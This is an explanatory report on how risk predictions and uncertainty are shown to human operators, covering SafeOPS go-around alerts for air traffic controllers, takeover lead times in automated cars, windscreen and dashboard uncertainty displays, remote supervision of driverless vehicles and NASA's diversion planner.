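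The miss rate stayed within the permitted limit across 10 sets of training data, each tested on 500 runs. Versions that compared recent readings directly, without predicting ahead, raised more false alarms. But a simpler monitor, which predicted sideways acceleration and alerted when the predicted value came near its limit, did better than the one based on similar states. Looking for similar failures may be unnecessary when the danger is a known limit on something the aircraft can measure. It is more useful when the danger is hard to define, such as a combination of loads that takes engineers hours to analyse or a situation that experienced pilots judge to be unsafe.

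No pilots took part, and a quarter of a second is probably too short for a pilot to respond. In *ERP Correlates of Verbal and Numerical Probabilities in Risky Choices*, 25 people took 0.61 to 0.71 seconds on average to make a choice after seeing a probability as a number, and 0.66 to 0.75 seconds when they saw it in words. Choosing whether to gamble is a different task from aborting a manoeuvre, and a pilot waiting for the signal might react faster. But the pilot would still have to notice the alert and move the controls, and the aircraft would then need time to respond.

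To give a longer lead time, the model would have to predict further ahead, which would probably make it less accurate. The rudder inputs also last only two seconds in total, which limits how much earlier an alert could come. An alert this late would work better as a trigger for an automatic recovery, like the quadcopter's return to a safe path, than as a message to the pilot.

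## Predicted go-arounds on the air traffic controller's radar screen

In a go-around, the pilots break off a landing, add power, climb away, usually along a route published for the purpose, and rejoin the queue to land. The usual rate is one to three per thousand approaches, according to Hernández, Beller and colleagues (2022) in *Time in Advance Go-Around Predictions for Decision Support in Air Traffic Management*. A common reason is an unstable approach, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise outside the limits for a safe landing.

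Going around is a standard manoeuvre, but it can bring two aircraft too close together. When a busy airport uses one runway for landings and take-offs, the tower controller has each departing aircraft take off between two arrivals. If the second arrival then goes around, it climbs away just behind the departing aircraft, possibly faster, and at some airports the two planned routes conflict. The controller must keep the aircraft at least 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) apart horizontally or 300 metres vertically, and may have to turn one of them or limit its climb.

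The controller often learns of a go-around late, because pilots fly and steer the aircraft before they talk to the tower. According to *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information* (Humm and Abate, 2022), the call can come several tens of seconds after the go-around starts. An aircraft flying at 135 knots covers more than a nautical mile in 30 seconds. The controller may notice the go-around sooner on the radar or through the window, unless cloud hides the aircraft.

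SafeOPS, a European research project that ended in 2022, tried to predict go-arounds and show them on the tower controller's radar screen. Although the controller supervises aircraft flown by human crews rather than an autonomous vehicle, the display problem is the same as the ship operator's. Both watch a process that someone or something else controls and that almost always goes well, and both must decide whether an uncertain prediction justifies a disruptive early intervention.

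### Predictions from the last ten miles

The SafeOPS team trained separate models for Frankfurt and Munich airports on nearly two years of flights, using the position signals that aircraft broadcast and routine airport weather reports. SafeOPS's *Complete Data Pipeline Description and ML Solution* describes the first version of the model, which predicted once per approach, at 4 nautical miles from the runway, whether the aircraft would land or go around. It used readings of the flight path, the weather and conditions at the airport, taken every half nautical mile between 10 and 4 nautical miles from the runway. The model was a large set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

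The team reported the model's precision (its positive predictive value) and its recall (its hit rate). Precision was 0.90 at Frankfurt and 0.91 at Munich, while recall was only 0.43 and 0.21. Crews at both airports went around about 35 times in 10,000 approaches, so the figures work out roughly as follows:

| Per 10,000 approaches | Frankfurt | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Go-arounds with an alert | 15 | 7 |
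| Go-arounds without an alert | 20 | 28 |
| Landings with a false alert | 2 | 1 |
| Landings without an alert | 9,963 | 9,964 |

An alert is much more informative than the absence of one. It raises the chance of a go-around from 0.35% to about 90%, while the absence of an alert lowers the chance only to 0.20% at Frankfurt and 0.28% at Munich. A display at Munich could truthfully state that it is right 99.7% of the time when it gives no alert, but so is a tool that never gives one. In the drone experiment, the equivalent figure helped people decide when to stop checking, but the base rate there was 30%. The *SafeOPS Final Project Results Report* (Beller, Abate and colleagues, 2023) warns that controllers must not treat the absence of an alert as a prediction that the aircraft will land.

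The model misses so many go-arounds partly because its data are sparse. The position data had a resolution of about ten seconds, and the weather reports came out only every 20 minutes. The data also cover only the approaching aircraft and the weather, so the model can't predict a go-around that the controller orders, for instance because another aircraft is still on the runway.

The team also put precision ahead of recall, because false alarms could make controllers lose confidence in the tool. Figuet et al. (2020) made a different trade-off in a model for Zurich airport, which caught half of all go-arounds, compared with Munich's 21%, and had a false-alarm rate below 7%. But go-arounds are so rare that only 2% of the Zurich model's predictions came true, as Hernández and colleagues point out (the calculation is the same as for the airport baggage detector). A controller who acted on every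 prediction would do so about 50 times for each go-around the model correctly predicted.

An earlier prediction gives the controller more options but usually rests on less evidence, a trade-off that also affects warnings to drivers of automated cars. *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) reports results for a later Munich model that made predictions at three distances from the runway. The model predicted 34% of go-arounds at 2 nautical miles, 21% at 4 and 8% at 6.

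Precision stayed near 90% at all three distances, but the figure for 6 nautical miles is very uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a test set with 129 go-arounds, in which the model gave 11 alerts at that distance and 10 were correct. The 95% Wilson interval for 10 out of 11 is 62% to 98%.

### Interviews with nine controllers

SafeOPS held eleven workshops between July 2021 and February 2022, and interviewed nine controllers in four-hour sessions. Because the prediction tool was not ready for live use, the controllers watched animations based on real traffic. When the system predicted a go-around, the aircraft's yellow marker changed colour and the letters "GA" appeared.

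All nine controllers wanted the alert as early as possible. They usually first check an arriving aircraft's label when it is 8 to 10 nautical miles out, so an alert would be useful from then on. The animations showed the alert at 4 nautical miles, which the controllers agreed was close to the last point where they could still change their plans.

Six of the nine controllers preferred a plain warning to a percentage, with the warning appearing only above a set probability, typically 90% or higher. Two said the percentage was hard to understand and distracting, because they would spend time working out what it meant for the chance of a go-around. Four worried that a number beside the call sign could look like part of it. Humm and Abate add that controllers look at each aircraft for only a few seconds and don't try to remember a changing figure between glances.

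Other controllers saw some value in the probability. Two said they understood it, and one liked being able to watch it rise or fall. Some changed their minds during the discussion.

Controllers also disagreed about whether the display should show the cause of the predicted go-around. Two called it the only important information missing from the display, while four said that reading it would take too long. When asked more generally about details such as the weather or the stability of the approach, seven wanted them only on request, for example by clicking on the aircraft. A controller might have time to look when an aircraft is still 10 nautical miles away and traffic is light, but once the go-around has started, the reason no longer matters for keeping the aircraft apart.

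Seven of the nine controllers said how often they used the display would depend on its reliability. They were not very worried about individual errors. If the system failed to predict a go-around, it would surprise them, as go-arounds do now. If the system predicted one and the aircraft landed, they expected a loss of capacity but no safety problem.

These counts should be treated with some caution because the interviews were open discussions in which not everyone answered the same questions. At least two controllers were also interviewed together, so their answers may not be independent.

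### Holding a departure because of a low probability

The researchers also asked controllers how their work would change if the tool showed a probability close to 100%, or one of 50% or less. In both cases, the controllers thought they might hold the departing aircraft on the ground until the arrival had landed or gone around. Humm and Abate explain that a controller has to put safety ahead of capacity. In good weather, if both aircraft were in the same wake-turbulence class, the controller could instead let the departure take off and watch the arrival closely, especially if the probability was low.

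When a controller holds a departure, a take-off slot goes unused. If each gap between arrivals has room for only one departure, the aircraft has to wait for another gap, and the queue behind it may have to wait too. A display that often showed low probabilities could therefore reduce the number of flights an airport handles, even if every probability was accurate.

Yet controllers already accept some risk, since any approach has about a 0.35% chance of ending in a go-around. As with the ship operator's decision to break off a job, the probability that justifies holding a departure depends on how bad a conflict is compared with a lost slot. If preventing one conflict were worth losing 20 slots, and every go-around behind a departure caused a conflict, the threshold would be 5%. The Zurich model's precision is 2%, so under these assumptions, holding departures on its predictions would not be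 worth the lost slots.

The controllers' answers about low probabilities therefore fit poorly with their wish for a 90% threshold. If a 50% chance of a go-around is enough to make them hold a departure, an alert that sounds only at 90% will miss some cases where they would want to act. But "50% or less" covers any probability from 50% down to almost zero, and the controllers were imagining a tool they had never used, so their answers don't show at what probability they would actually start holding departures.

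The 90% threshold also differs from the 90% precision that the project achieved. If a well-calibrated tool alerts only when the probability is at least 90%, more than 90% of its alerts will be right on average, because some of the probabilities will be higher. A tool can reach 90% precision while giving some alerts at 75% and others at 99%. CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* reports that controllers would accept missed go-arounds if the predicted ones carried "90 % confidence", which could refer to either the threshold or the precision.

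### Conflict alerts that look 2 and 20 minutes ahead

Controllers already use software that predicts when two aircraft will come too close. Humm and Abate describe three common kinds:

| Tool | Looks ahead | Main data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term conflict alert | 1–2 minutes | Radar tracks | Warn of an imminent loss of separation |
| Tactical controller tool | 5–8 minutes | Radar tracks, flight plans or both | Check and correct current instructions |
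| Medium-term conflict detection | Up to 20–30 minutes | Flight plans and controllers' instructions | Plan ahead |

A short-term conflict alert extends each aircraft's current track into the near future. If two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow, a red "ALRT" flashes on their labels. The alert gives no probability. Some versions don't account for planned changes of course or height, so they raise a false alarm when an aircraft is about to level off safely below another. Controllers can also overlook the small flashing tag when their workload is heavy.

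Medium-term detection uses planned routes instead of extending the present track. With up to 20 minutes to spare, and sometimes more, a controller can compare several solutions and choose a small change or wait until the forecast becomes clearer.

Humm and Abate see a fundamental difference between these tools and SafeOPS, because the existing tools calculate where aircraft will go if nothing changes, while SafeOPS estimates a probability. The difference may be smaller for the controller. Pilots and controllers do change things, so the calculated conflicts are also uncertain. Controllers are therefore used to acting on alerts that show no probability and sometimes prove false.

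A go-around alert at 4 nautical miles appears about as early as a short-term conflict alert, but its purpose is closer to planning, because no conflict exists yet and the departing aircraft may still be on the ground. Humm and Abate therefore treat it as advisory and recommend that it not distract from more urgent warnings. Several controllers wanted to reserve red for go-arounds already under way. Two pointed out that orange would match the colours of the existing conflict alerts. Humm and Abate also recommend adding the letters "GA" so that the meaning doesn't depend on colour alone.

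### Testing alerts at three distances

Beller, Özer and colleagues describe a simple simulation in which five controllers tried out the alerts between June and August 2022. One aircraft was waiting to take off while another approached the same runway at 135 knots in poor visibility. In some runs, the approaching aircraft began a go-around 0.9 nautical miles from the runway. The researchers scripted the alerts instead of using the real model, so they could compare correct and false ones.

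| Alert given at | Lead time | Closest distance after a go-around | Effect of a correct alert on traffic | Effect of a false alert on traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | – | 3.6 km | – | – |
| 2 nautical miles | 29 seconds | 3.8 km | None | None |
| 4 nautical miles | 83 seconds | 4.5 km | None | Unnecessary go-around |
| 6 nautical miles | 136 seconds | 5.5 km | Lost departure slot | Lost departure slot |

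(The lead times follow from the aircraft's speed, ignoring wind.)

Without an alert, the two aircraft came within 1.9 nautical miles horizontally while less than 300 metres apart vertically, which breaks the separation rules. An alert at 2 nautical miles made no real difference, because the departing aircraft already had permission to take off. With a correct alert at 4 or 6 nautical miles, the aircraft stayed more than 1,000 metres apart vertically whenever they were within 3 nautical miles horizontally. The controller also had to make only one instruction or coordination call while both aircraft were in the air, instead of three.

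When the arriving aircraft was 6 nautical miles out, the departing aircraft had not yet entered the runway. The controllers held the departure and let the arrival continue, so a false alert meant losing a take-off slot, but the arriving aircraft could still land.

When the arriving aircraft was 4 nautical miles out, the departing aircraft was already lined up on the runway. The controllers held it there, which blocked the runway, so they had to order the arriving aircraft to go around. If the alert was false, the arriving aircraft would have landed, and its crew flew a demanding manoeuvre unnecessarily, although separation was still safe. Figuet et al. (2023) estimate that flights landing 10 to 25 minutes after a go-around take 30 to 100 seconds longer, depending on the airport, and that the disruption can last up to an hour.

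This tactic also makes the tool's accuracy harder to judge from its record, because every alert at 4 nautical miles would lead to a go-around and even false alerts would appear correct. The opposite happens when the ship operator prevents a drift, which makes a correct warning look false. The record has to show who started each go-around, but even then it can't show whether an aircraft that the controller sent around would have landed.

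In the final project report, Beller and colleagues estimate that, per 10,000 approaches, the tool would improve safety in about 7 go-arounds, while about 3 approaches would involve a lost slot or an unnecessary go-around. Whether the benefit outweighs the disruption depends on how much worse a conflict is than a delay, which the project left to a later cost-benefit study. The safety benefit applies mainly in heavy traffic at airports where the routes conflict.

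The exercise covered only one type of aircraft and one traffic situation. Its successor, *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* by Beller, Özer and colleagues (2024), used automated simulations to cover a wider range of conditions. It confirmed that when the model predicts a go-around, the new procedure could increase the distance between the aircraft and avoid breaches of the separation rules. Automated simulations can't test whether controllers notice an alert, understand it or follow it too readily.

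### A plain alert or a percentage

There is a strong case for showing busy controllers a plain alert without a number. If every alert means a probability of at least 90%, knowing whether it is 92% or 96% will rarely change what the controller does, but reading the number takes time. SafeOPS reports that during busy periods, controllers would rather have exact information than a probability they don't know how to act on. Humm and Abate warn that people misread probabilities, for example by treating a fairly high one as very high. They recommend leaving out the number and hiding medium and low probabilities.

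The experiment with faulty containers somewhat supports this advice, because people did best with a simple alarm that had a fairly high threshold. But neither the SafeOPS interviews nor the simulation compared a plain alert with a percentage. The interviews recorded what controllers preferred, and the simulation tested what they could achieve by acting on an alert.

The best argument for showing the probability is that the right threshold depends on the situation. A false alert wastes one take-off slot at 6 nautical miles but causes an unnecessary go-around at 4. In clear weather, the controller may be able to let the departure go and keep the two aircraft apart by sight. If no aircraft is waiting to depart, acting on the alert may have no drawback. A controller who sees a probability of 60% can weigh these factors, but a display with a fixed 90% threshold would not show that prediction.

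Other developers provide changing probabilities. ATAC's *GAPS SBIR* describes an American service under development that continuously updates its predictions until touchdown. In a master's thesis, Zuazo Angulo built a real-time controller interface using a model that was over 80% accurate up to two minutes before a go-around. As with the ship assistant, that accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how common go-arounds were in the test data.

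Continuous updates would suit the controller who wanted to see whether a go-around was becoming more likely. But they would also bring back the distraction that most of the others wanted to avoid, and the alert could switch on and off if the probability kept crossing the threshold.

Software could adjust the threshold for the distance, the weather and whether a departure is waiting, and change the marker's colour only when holding the departure would be worthwhile. The controller would still see one simple alert, without the number. But the airport would have to decide in advance how many delayed flights it would accept to prevent one conflict, and the controller might not know why a 40% risk triggered an alert in fog but not in sunshine.

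Controllers need some numbers, though not necessarily on the radar screen. They said their response to a prediction would depend on the tool's accuracy, and seven of the nine wanted an official document explaining the display's states and limits. The SafeOPS team likewise found that users preferred to get explanations in training and debriefings rather than during busy operations. In training for the first Munich model, controllers could learn that about nine in ten alerts are followed by a go-around, and that the model misses about four in five go-arounds.

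## How far ahead to predict: automated cars and the driver who may have to take over

A risk of 1% means little until the display states what period it covers. If a system has a steady 1% chance of failing in any given minute, it has a 99% chance of getting through that minute. Its chance of getting through 30 minutes is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%, so the risk over half an hour is about 26%. For a risk p per period and n periods:

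> risk over n periods = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

(Multiplying 1% by 30 gives 30%, which is slightly too high because it counts a half-hour with two failures twice.)

| Time horizon | Risk at a steady 1% per minute |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0.05% |
| 1 minute | 1% |
| 5 minutes | 4.9% |
| 10 minutes | 9.6% |
| 30 minutes | 26% |
| 1 hour | 45% |

The horizon also determines when an alarm sounds. With a threshold of 5%, an alarm with a five-minute horizon would never sound for this system, but one with a ten-minute horizon would sound constantly.

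Real risks are rarely spread evenly over time. A car 40 seconds from roadworks might have almost no chance of trouble in the next 30 seconds and a 10% chance in the next minute. Spreading that 10% evenly would wrongly suggest a 5% risk in the first 30 seconds. A designer therefore needs to know when the danger is likely to come to convert a risk from one horizon to another.

### Early warnings and late ones

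As with go-arounds, an earlier warning leaves more time to act but is harder to get right, because more can change before the event. In road traffic, predictions can go wrong within seconds. In a standard test of one program that forecasts the paths of other vehicles, its predictions of their positions three seconds ahead were off by about 4.2 metres. That is more than the width of a typical motorway lane, although some of the error may be along the road rather than across it. Researchers in Ulm later used the program in a windscreen display.

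Suppose a car's cameras spot traffic cones 15 seconds ahead, and in half of such cases the cones turn out to be on the hard shoulder. If the car immediately asks the driver to take over, half of its requests will be unnecessary. If it waits until the cones are 6 seconds away, nearly all its requests may be right, but the driver has 9 fewer seconds to respond. The car could instead give an early notice that takes little effort to follow, such as "look up, possible lane closure", and ask the driver to take over only when it is more certain.

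### How long drivers take

How late a car can ask its driver to take over depends on the driver. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues explain in *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations* (2024) that at Level 3 the driver must be ready to step in when the car asks. A Level 4 vehicle should be able to reach a safe state by itself, though a remote operations centre usually supports it.

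Researchers call the lead time of a takeover request the time budget. It is how long the car would take to reach a situation it can't handle if it kept its present speed and lane. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 33 metres per second, so a situation 233 metres ahead leaves 7 seconds.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. They define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In an analysis of 520 results by Zhang and colleagues (2019), average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. In manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers, the mean was 1.14 seconds. Liang and colleagues take this difference as a sign that real cars and simulators give different results, but people who test cars for manufacturers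 are probably also more alert than most drivers.

Drivers take over more slowly in heavy traffic. In a simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), younger drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation and the driver's age made little difference. In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2018), younger drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds, and older drivers who had been reading took 4.3 seconds.

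A car can't rely on these averages, because a minority of drivers take much longer. In the heavy traffic in Körber's study, the standard deviation was 1.17 seconds. If the times followed a log-normal curve, a common shape for data with a long upper tail, about one driver in 20 would need more than 5.7 seconds and one in 100 more than 7, so the slowest drivers would use up a seven-second time budget before they began to steer or brake.

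### Testing different lead times

Seven seconds is nevertheless a common choice in experiments. Liang and colleagues compare the lead times that researchers tested with those they went on to recommend. Four examples are the experiments by Gold and colleagues (2013), Huang and Pitts (2022), Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024):

| Experiment | Speed (km/h) | Lead times tested (s) | Mean takeover times (s) | Recommended lead time (s) |
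|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 120 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | 7 or more |
| Huang and Pitts | 97 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 7 |
| Shahini | 64 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 8 or more |
| Wu | 60 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 15 |

Drivers generally took over faster when they had less time, but people under time pressure also tend to overreact and control the car less well. Response time alone therefore can't show that a display made drivers safer.

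In eight of the eleven experiments in the full comparison, researchers recommended the longest lead time they had tested, or a longer one, so those experiments can't show when extra time stops helping. Wan and Wu (2018) tested lead times from 3 to 60 seconds and settled on 10. According to the review, more time brings little extra safety beyond some point, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Older people in a study by Yin and Pan (2020) preferred 45 seconds to 15, but they were judging how the handover felt.

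Liang and colleagues propose adapting the lead time to each situation by adding a safety buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time. The recommended lead times in their comparison imply an average buffer of 6 seconds, although this partly reflects which lead times the researchers tested. In one experiment that varied the buffer directly, 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions below the chosen rate. With that buffer, a driver with a predicted takeover time of 4.3 seconds would get at least 8.3 seconds of warning.

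The car must predict how long its driver will need to take over. *From prediction to prevention* (2026) describes a model that combines mental workload, driving style and the current risk on motorway ramps, based on 44 people in a driving simulator. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* describes another program, DeepTake, and suggests comparing its predicted takeover time with how far ahead the car can detect trouble. If the driver needs 8 seconds and the car can detect trouble only 6 seconds ahead, the request will come too late, however it is worded. The car would have to slow down or stop by itself, or get the driver's attention back before any trouble appeared.

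### Showing the car's falling certainty

A car could also show its certainty all the time, so the driver can see it fall before the car asks them to take over. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tried a simple version, a human-like symbol that appeared when the automation reached its limits. (This is a different Beller from the SafeOPS researcher.) *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) reports that drivers who saw the symbol had more time left before a collision when they took over, trusted the car more and were more aware of the situation. Helldin and colleagues (2013) used a row of bars to show how well the car could keep driving itself. Their drivers also took over sooner but trusted the car less.

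The two displays had similar effects on takeovers but opposite effects on trust, so a designer who chose by trust ratings could easily reject a useful one. Jansen, Colley and colleagues suggest in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (2025) that the bars lowered trust because they gave no reason for the uncertainty. They also cite Peintner and colleagues (2022), who found that both bars and percentages reduced trust and made people take longer to interact with the car.

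A driver who is reading won't notice bars on the dashboard. Kunze and colleagues therefore put the information in a strip of light at the edge of the driver's view and in a vibrating seat, leaving the driver's eyes free for the road.

### A risk measure based on escape routes

Any such display needs a measure of danger that rises early enough. A common one is time to collision, the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives a time to collision of 3 seconds. But this measure leaves out a car in the next lane that is about to cut in.

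Cui, Jha and colleagues, in *iPrism*, propose measuring how much the other vehicles reduce the car's escape routes, which are the paths it could take over the next few seconds without hitting anything. Their program simulates different combinations of steering, braking and acceleration to find the space the car could safely reach. It then repeats the calculation as if the other vehicles weren't there:

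> risk score = (space without other vehicles − space with them) ÷ space without other vehicles

If the other vehicles cut the reachable space from 100 units to 25, the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means they don't reduce the space at all, and a score of 1 means they leave none. The score isn't a probability, so a display shouldn't present 0.75 as a 75% chance of crashing.

The researchers tested the score in 4,810 simulated scenes based on common kinds of crash. They measured lead time as the unbroken period before a crash during which a measure showed any risk above zero. One baseline was planner KL-divergence, which estimates how much a car's planned path would change if it detected the surrounding vehicles imperfectly. The table gives average lead times in seconds:

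| Measure | Car cuts in from behind | Car cuts in from ahead | Car ahead slows down | Car hit from behind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape routes | 2.94 | 8.37 | 2.22 | 1.23 | 3.69 |
| Distance to vehicle in path | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.50 | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| Time to collision | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.30 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Planner KL-divergence | 0.75 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 0.01 | 0.75 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 4.9 times longer lead time comes from comparing the escape-route score with planner KL-divergence (3.69 seconds against 0.75). The score's lead time was 4.4 times that of time to collision and 2.7 times that of distance. When the car ahead slowed down, both of these simpler measures gave an earlier warning than the escape-route score.

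The test also favoured long lead times, because any risk above zero counted as a warning and the comparison did not include a false-alarm rate. In recordings of ordinary driving, more than 90% of scores were 0.02 or lower, while scores in the simulated crash scenes exceeded 0.25. A threshold between those values might avoid most false alarms, but it would also shorten the lead time. The program also had the advantage of using the paths that the other vehicles actually took, which a car on the road has to guess.

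Even 3.69 seconds of warning is only about a second more than the average takeover time, and the 1.23 seconds before a rear-end crash is less than half the average takeover time. Like the quarter-second warning for test pilots, this warning is better suited to triggering an automatic response than to alerting a person. Cui and colleagues used the score mainly to train a controller that brakes or accelerates automatically. It prevented 67.8% of the crashes that the original driving program had failed to avoid, compared with 30.7% for a controller based on time to collision.

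### Predicting when the cameras will fail

A car can also get into trouble by misreading the road. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor that predicts such mistakes from the conditions. It groups past images by weather, surroundings, time of day and image quality, and calculates how often the car's vision software made mistakes in each group. Each group has a typical example, such as a clear day on a city street with moderate contrast, and a readable rule linking the group's conditions to reliable or unreliable vision.

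The share of mistakes in a group works like the negative-outcome rate for a ship's similar states. A driver could understand a message such as "the cameras often miss objects on dark, wet streets" and know what to watch for. The monitor assesses present conditions and doesn't forecast when a failure will happen, but a navigation system with route and weather data could look up the conditions expected a few minutes ahead.

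Salvi and colleagues add a margin for sampling error, using the simple textbook formula that fails for small counts. The rate includes harmless mistakes, so they separately work out how often a mistake would lead to a hazard. In their tests on recorded driving, the monitor improved safety more than other recent monitors did, while still letting the car drive itself. They did not test whether drivers understood the rules or acted on them.

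### Uncertainty on the windscreen

Researchers at Ulm University have instead tried drawing the car's perceptions and predictions directly over the road, on a simulated windscreen display. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (2022), Colley, Rädler and colleagues showed 216 people a video of a ride through a busy city centre and asked them to imagine sitting in an automated car. Each person saw one of eight versions, which combined three kinds of overlay or left them out:

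- Detection coloured in the pedestrians, vehicles and signs that the car had recognised.
- Prediction put symbols above pedestrians to show whether they were likely to cross, and drew arrows for the expected paths of other vehicles. The arrows were bluer where the car was more certain.
- Planning drew the car's own intended path in the same way.

People who saw the predictions rated their mental workload at 12.4 out of 20, compared with 9.9 for those who didn't, and found the screen more cluttered. They also rated the car's ability to recognise pedestrians lower (4.5 out of 7, compared with 5.7). This could be an improvement if, as the researchers suspect, people who see no overlays expect too much of the car. But the study didn't compare the ratings with how many pedestrians the software recognised.

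The 2023 paper concentrated on paths. In its first study, 280 people saw a simulated ride either with no overlay or with one of twelve designs for showing certainty, which varied in shape, colour and transparency. Colley and colleagues conclude that colour conveys uncertainty best, but none of the designs differed significantly from the others or from the plain video in trust, perceived safety or workload. In the coloured designs, every line ran from blue near the vehicle to red at its far end. This showed that predictions become less certain further ahead, but not whether the current scene was harder to predict than the previous one.

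In the second study, 238 people watched video of a real drive overlaid with paths from working prediction and planning software. Predictions reached three seconds ahead, and the display showed only the most likely path for each vehicle. Trust averaged 3.71 out of 5 among people who saw the car's own planned path and 3.41 among those who didn't. In the 2022 study, the same kind of overlay had lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11. The videos, the software and the drawing style all differed, so it isn't clear what caused the reversal. The 2023 paper's summary also says the predicted paths improved perceived safety, although the difference was not statistically significant.

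Jansen and colleagues then had 50 people watch six eight-minute rides, one each morning and evening for three days. The overlays did not show how certain the software was, so viewers had to judge that from its visible mistakes, such as a statue marked as a person or symbols that flickered above a pedestrian. Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, and perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to +3.

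Every participant saw the overlays, so people might have grown just as comfortable without them. The same software produced the overlays on all three days, so the rise in trust probably reflects familiarity rather than better performance. Of the 25 people who left comments, 10 complained about wrong or unstable overlays.

The Ulm studies recorded how people felt about a video, and none measured takeovers. The 2025 study assumed a car in which the passenger could not intervene. One participant wrote that they wanted to be able to grab the wheel immediately. The results may help a company make passengers feel comfortable, but they don't show whether a Level 3 driver would take over sooner or at the right moments.

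### Supervising several driverless vehicles

When a driverless vehicle gets stuck, the person who helps may be in a distant control room. The vehicle can often stop and wait, but the person may take longer to respond. In a study led by Newcastle University (2024), a reading task slowed remote drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds, a delay that would by itself use up most of a seven-second warning.

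A remote supervisor may also have several vehicles to watch. Researchers at Coventry University concluded that one person can safely monitor up to five (Rogerson, 2025, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*). *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (2026) describes the same experiment, in which Bogg and Birrell tested part of the risk display. Their 24 participants watched videos from three, five, seven or nine vehicles at a time and decided which ones needed a remote driver. Each video had a coloured border for risk, a stopwatch showing how long the vehicle had been stopped, and a short text giving the reason, such as "Stopped At Traffic Lights".

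The border normally turned from green to amber once a vehicle had stood still for 10 seconds. In each trial, the researchers left out this change for one long stop, expecting participants to miss more vehicles that needed help. Participants instead intervened more often, both when help was needed and when it wasn't.

Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel a strong urge to act when a vehicle stands still, and that the amber border calmed them by implying that the vehicle was aware of its situation. A simpler explanation lies in the instructions, which defined green as not stopped and amber as stopped, but probably only for a while. A stationary vehicle with a green border therefore looked faulty, and calling for help was sensible. The altered stop was also always a vehicle's last in the trial, so its timing may have affected how people responded.

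The researchers recommend that a vehicle send a confirmation when all is well and nothing when it is unsure. A missing confirmation could prompt supervisors to step in, but they would have to notice its absence while watching several screens, and a lost connection would look the same. An explicit "unsure" message would avoid that confusion, though the experiment didn't test one.

The text had the strongest influence. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it didn't. They were also more likely to intervene the longer a vehicle stood still, whether or not it needed help. More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Participants could see how long the vehicle had been waiting but not the passengers' progress, and some asked for a camera inside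 or more messages. Showing the usual length of such a stop beside the stopwatch might also have helped them judge whether a 40-second wait was a reason to worry.

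## Explaining a high risk: diversion advice for pilots

In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, people supervising driverless vehicles relied most on the short text that gave the reason for a stop. A risk score can also come with reasons, and NASA tested what those reasons add when pilots have to divert aircraft to other airports.

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues describe the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. NASA designed the program for a future in which airliners fly with fewer crew and an operator on the ground helps several of them at once. When an aircraft can't land at its planned destination, the planner estimates the risk of each runway within 200 nautical miles (370 km) based on the weather, crosswind, runway length and surface, terrain and number of people living under the approach. It then recommends the runway with the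 lowest risk.

Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators. Each worked through six scenarios under time pressure and had to find landing sites for six aircraft in each scenario. Three of the aircraft were low-risk flights, for which the planner's best option had an 80–100% chance of success. The other three were high-risk flights, for which the best option had only a 40–65% chance.

The pilots used three versions of the display, each for two scenarios:

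- The recommendation alone gave the airport, the runway and its length, the type of approach and the distance.
- A second version added the probability of success, such as a 55% chance of completing the approach and landing.
- A third version added the probability and the reasons for it, covering the route, the approach and the landing.

In every version, pilots could open the weather broadcasts and approach charts behind the recommendation. "Success" meant landing at the first attempt, so a 55% chance of success meant a 45% chance of a go-around, not a crash. The sentence on the screen didn't mention go-arounds, and a pilot who thought the alternative was a crash would have greatly overestimated the danger.

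### Fewer checks on low-risk flights

Pilots trusted the planner most when they saw the reasons and least when they saw the recommendation alone. Sadler and colleagues also recorded how often pilots checked the data for the recommended airport and how often they looked into other airports:

| | Recommendation alone | Probability shown, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the recommended airport, low-risk flights | about 62% | 28–34% |
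| Checked the recommended airport, high-risk flights | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked into other airports, low-risk flights | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked into other airports, high-risk flights | 73% | 76–78% |

Showing the probability accounts for nearly all of the change. Adding the reasons did not significantly change how often pilots checked the recommendation or looked elsewhere.

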